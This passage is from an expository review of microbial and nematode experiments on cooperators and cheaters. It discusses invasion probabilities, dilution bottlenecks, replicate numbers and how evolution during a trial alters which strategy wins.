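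*Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (2021) adapts the model behind these experiments to a population that must evolve to escape extinction, and finds that it is extremely unlikely to do so when cheaters are present. Costly traits can persist in a changing environment, though. AZoLifeSciences' *Fluctuating Environments Stabilize a Self-Destructive Survival Strategy in Yeast* (2026) describes yeast cells that release toxins when glucose runs short, killing cells that arrive later and have not yet adapted. Cells that don't bear the cost of the toxins should spread, but according to the report, fluctuating conditions keep the trait stable.

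*Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) lists studies of microbes in which cooperators took over, cheaters took over, both persisted, or their numbers kept oscillating. It also presents a mathematical model of bacteria in a vessel with a constant flow of nutrients. Cooperators make a shared enzyme and can also live in a biofilm on the wall, where they keep more of the enzyme's benefit. The simulations used only conditions under which cooperators could live both in the biofilm and outside it when there were no cheaters, and then added cheaters. Both types persisted in 74.2 per cent of the simulations, the cheaters died out in 13.1 per cent, and the population collapsed in only 0.056 per cent. Without a biofilm, cheaters caused the system to collapse. The percentages depend on the ranges from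 which the model's parameters were drawn, but they show that the two-way score can cover only a small part of the possible outcomes.

### Why laboratory invaders come in large numbers

Sanchez and Gore started the cultures in their first experiment with 50 to 95 per cent cheaters. They did not put one cheater among millions of cooperators, so any claim about what would happen to a rare cheater is an inference from the map of trajectories.

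Such large numbers are needed partly because each cycle of growth ends in a dilution that discards most of the cells. At equilibrium, a well holds about 12 million cells, of which about 17,000 start the next cycle. A single cheater added to a full well would have a 1 in 667 chance of being among them. A cheater added just after a dilution that grew as fast as the other cells would pass on one descendant on average, but would still have about a 37 per cent chance of passing on none. Most single cheaters would be lost this way within a few days, whatever the game.

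Handling single individuals is also difficult. Chelo (2014), in *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans*, describes a procedure for a nematode worm that researchers can pick up one at a time. They move a small, known number of fluorescently marked worms into a resident population and count them for a few generations. Chelo notes that the need to manipulate individuals limits the number of species that can be used. Picking may also harm the worms. Because the marker may affect fitness, he suggests repeating the experiment with the marker on the residents. He also warns that the genotype best at invading may be the worst at resisting invasion, so both directions need testing.

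A third reason is the number of replicates. *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* (2019) examines mutators, strains with a high mutation rate that can spread along with the useful mutations they produce. In many experiments, mutators died out when they started rare and took over when they started common, as if selection favoured them only above a threshold. In simulations, each mutator had the same chance of taking over, about 1 in 1,800, regardless of how many there were at the start. With one or a few replicates, a small group would nearly always fail and a group of several thousand would nearly always win. The same pattern in cooperators could be mistaken for the critical mass discussed earlier.

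*Quantifying stochastic establishment of mutants in microbial adaptation* (Alexander, 2023) reviews ways to measure the fate of single microbial cells. One is to put a few cells in each of many wells, so that the number per well varies randomly around a known average m. If each cell independently founds a lasting lineage with probability p, a well shows growth with probability 1 − e^(−mp). Suppose that 30 of 96 wells (31 per cent) show growth when the average is two cells. Then p is only about 19 per cent, because some wells received several cells, any of which could have founded a lineage.

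The independence assumption can also be used to test for cooperation. If ten cells take over much more often than expected from ten independent attempts, they are probably helping one another. In the earlier well-mixed example with averaged payoffs, ten cooperators took over with probability 0.060, hardly more than the 0.057 expected under independence.

Alexander's methods measure establishment, meaning that a lineage has grown large enough to be safe from early loss. In the donation game with summed payoffs, establishment is practically the same as takeover. The two differ in the snowdrift game, where about half of the lone cheaters establish themselves but takeover comes, if at all, two billion steps later. Counting too early misses lineages that are still growing, so Alexander recommends checking repeatedly until the number of established lineages stops changing.

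When there are too few replicates to measure ψ directly, another option is to measure fitness and calculate ψ from it. Chelo estimates fitness by finding the value whose simulations best match the worm counts, and finds that 30 replicates are enough for an accurate estimate. Thirty replicates would be very few for measuring ψ directly, because even if none ended in a takeover, ψ could be as high as 9.5 per cent. But calculating ψ from fitness requires a model of how individuals reproduce and die. Alexander points out that two strains can have the same net growth even if one has many more divisions and deaths than the other, and that the strain with more of both is less likely to establish itself.

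Researchers use low-frequency invasions to test stability. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (2017) gives the example of testing whether an outcrossing population can resist a mutation that causes self-fertilisation. Hu (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, reports invasion probabilities for whole species entering microbial communities. Where species interact strongly, invasions succeed less often than the share of surviving species would predict, but successful ones change the community more. Studies of cheaters more often report the cheaters' final share than their probability of invading. For example, *Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* (2025) reports final shares for different starting mixtures of bacteria.

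### When the strategies change during the trial

One series of yeast experiments counted which side won. In *Environmental Stress Can Favor Cooperation by Triggering an Adaptive Race*, Waite (2013) mixed three engineered strains in equal numbers. Cooperators needed the nutrient lysine and released adenine, and their partners needed adenine and released lysine. Cheaters needed lysine but released nothing, which gave them a growth advantage of 1.8 per cent over the cooperators.

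With about half a million cells of each strain in a tube, the formula for k invaders gives the cooperators a practically zero chance of beating the cheaters. Yet cooperators dominated 31 of 64 cultures. Sampling error allows a true value from about 37 to 60 per cent, which is still far above the prediction. Cheaters dominated the other cultures, which then stopped growing and died because no cells supplied their partners with adenine.

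The cells had evolved. Lysine was so scarce that a mutation improving its uptake helped a cell far more than the 1.8 per cent advantage from cheating. Waite estimated that the best mutants doubled about every 3.4 hours, compared with about 18.5 hours for their ancestors. Whichever strain acquired the best mutation first took over the tube. The cooperators' chance of winning was therefore about equal to their initial share of the two competing strains, as it would be for neutral invaders. Cheating still gave an advantage, but it had little effect on which strain won.

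Later tests confirmed that the winning cells had changed. Cooperators isolated from tubes they had won outcompeted the original cheaters in 41 of 42 cultures, and cheaters isolated from tubes they had won outcompeted the original cooperators in all 48. Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013), in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, again found that either type could win by chance in this yeast system, and that growth in a spatial environment, where the same cells interact repeatedly, favoured the cooperators.

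Some of Waite's trials were also unfinished. He gave cooperators and cheaters the same improved lysine uptake and let them compete again in 17 cultures. Cooperators dominated 11 and cheaters four. The other two were still undecided after about 2,000 hours, and Waite left them out. Cooperators won 73 per cent of the decided cultures, and the figure for all 17 would be between 65 and 76 per cent, depending on how the undecided two ended. The small number of cultures adds more uncertainty than the omission, since 11 wins in 15 are compatible with a true win rate of about 45 to 92 per cent.

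Evolution during the trial has also reversed the result on sucrose. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024), yeast cooperators and cheaters grew together for 200 generations. The cheaters had the advantage at first, but the cooperators in all six lines adapted and came to outperform them. Each line had duplicated one or more glucose transporter genes, which probably let the cooperators take up more of the sugar they released. *Putting theory to the test* (2024) compares a model with four replicate cultures of cooperating and cheating bacteria. It attributes differences between the replicates to new, faster-growing mutants, which could arise in either type.

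A simulated cheater keeps the same payoff rule throughout a trial. In a living population, a longer trial gives the two strategies more time to reach an outcome, but it also makes it more likely that the competitors will have changed by the end. Chelo therefore limits the worm experiments to a few generations and compensates with more replicates.
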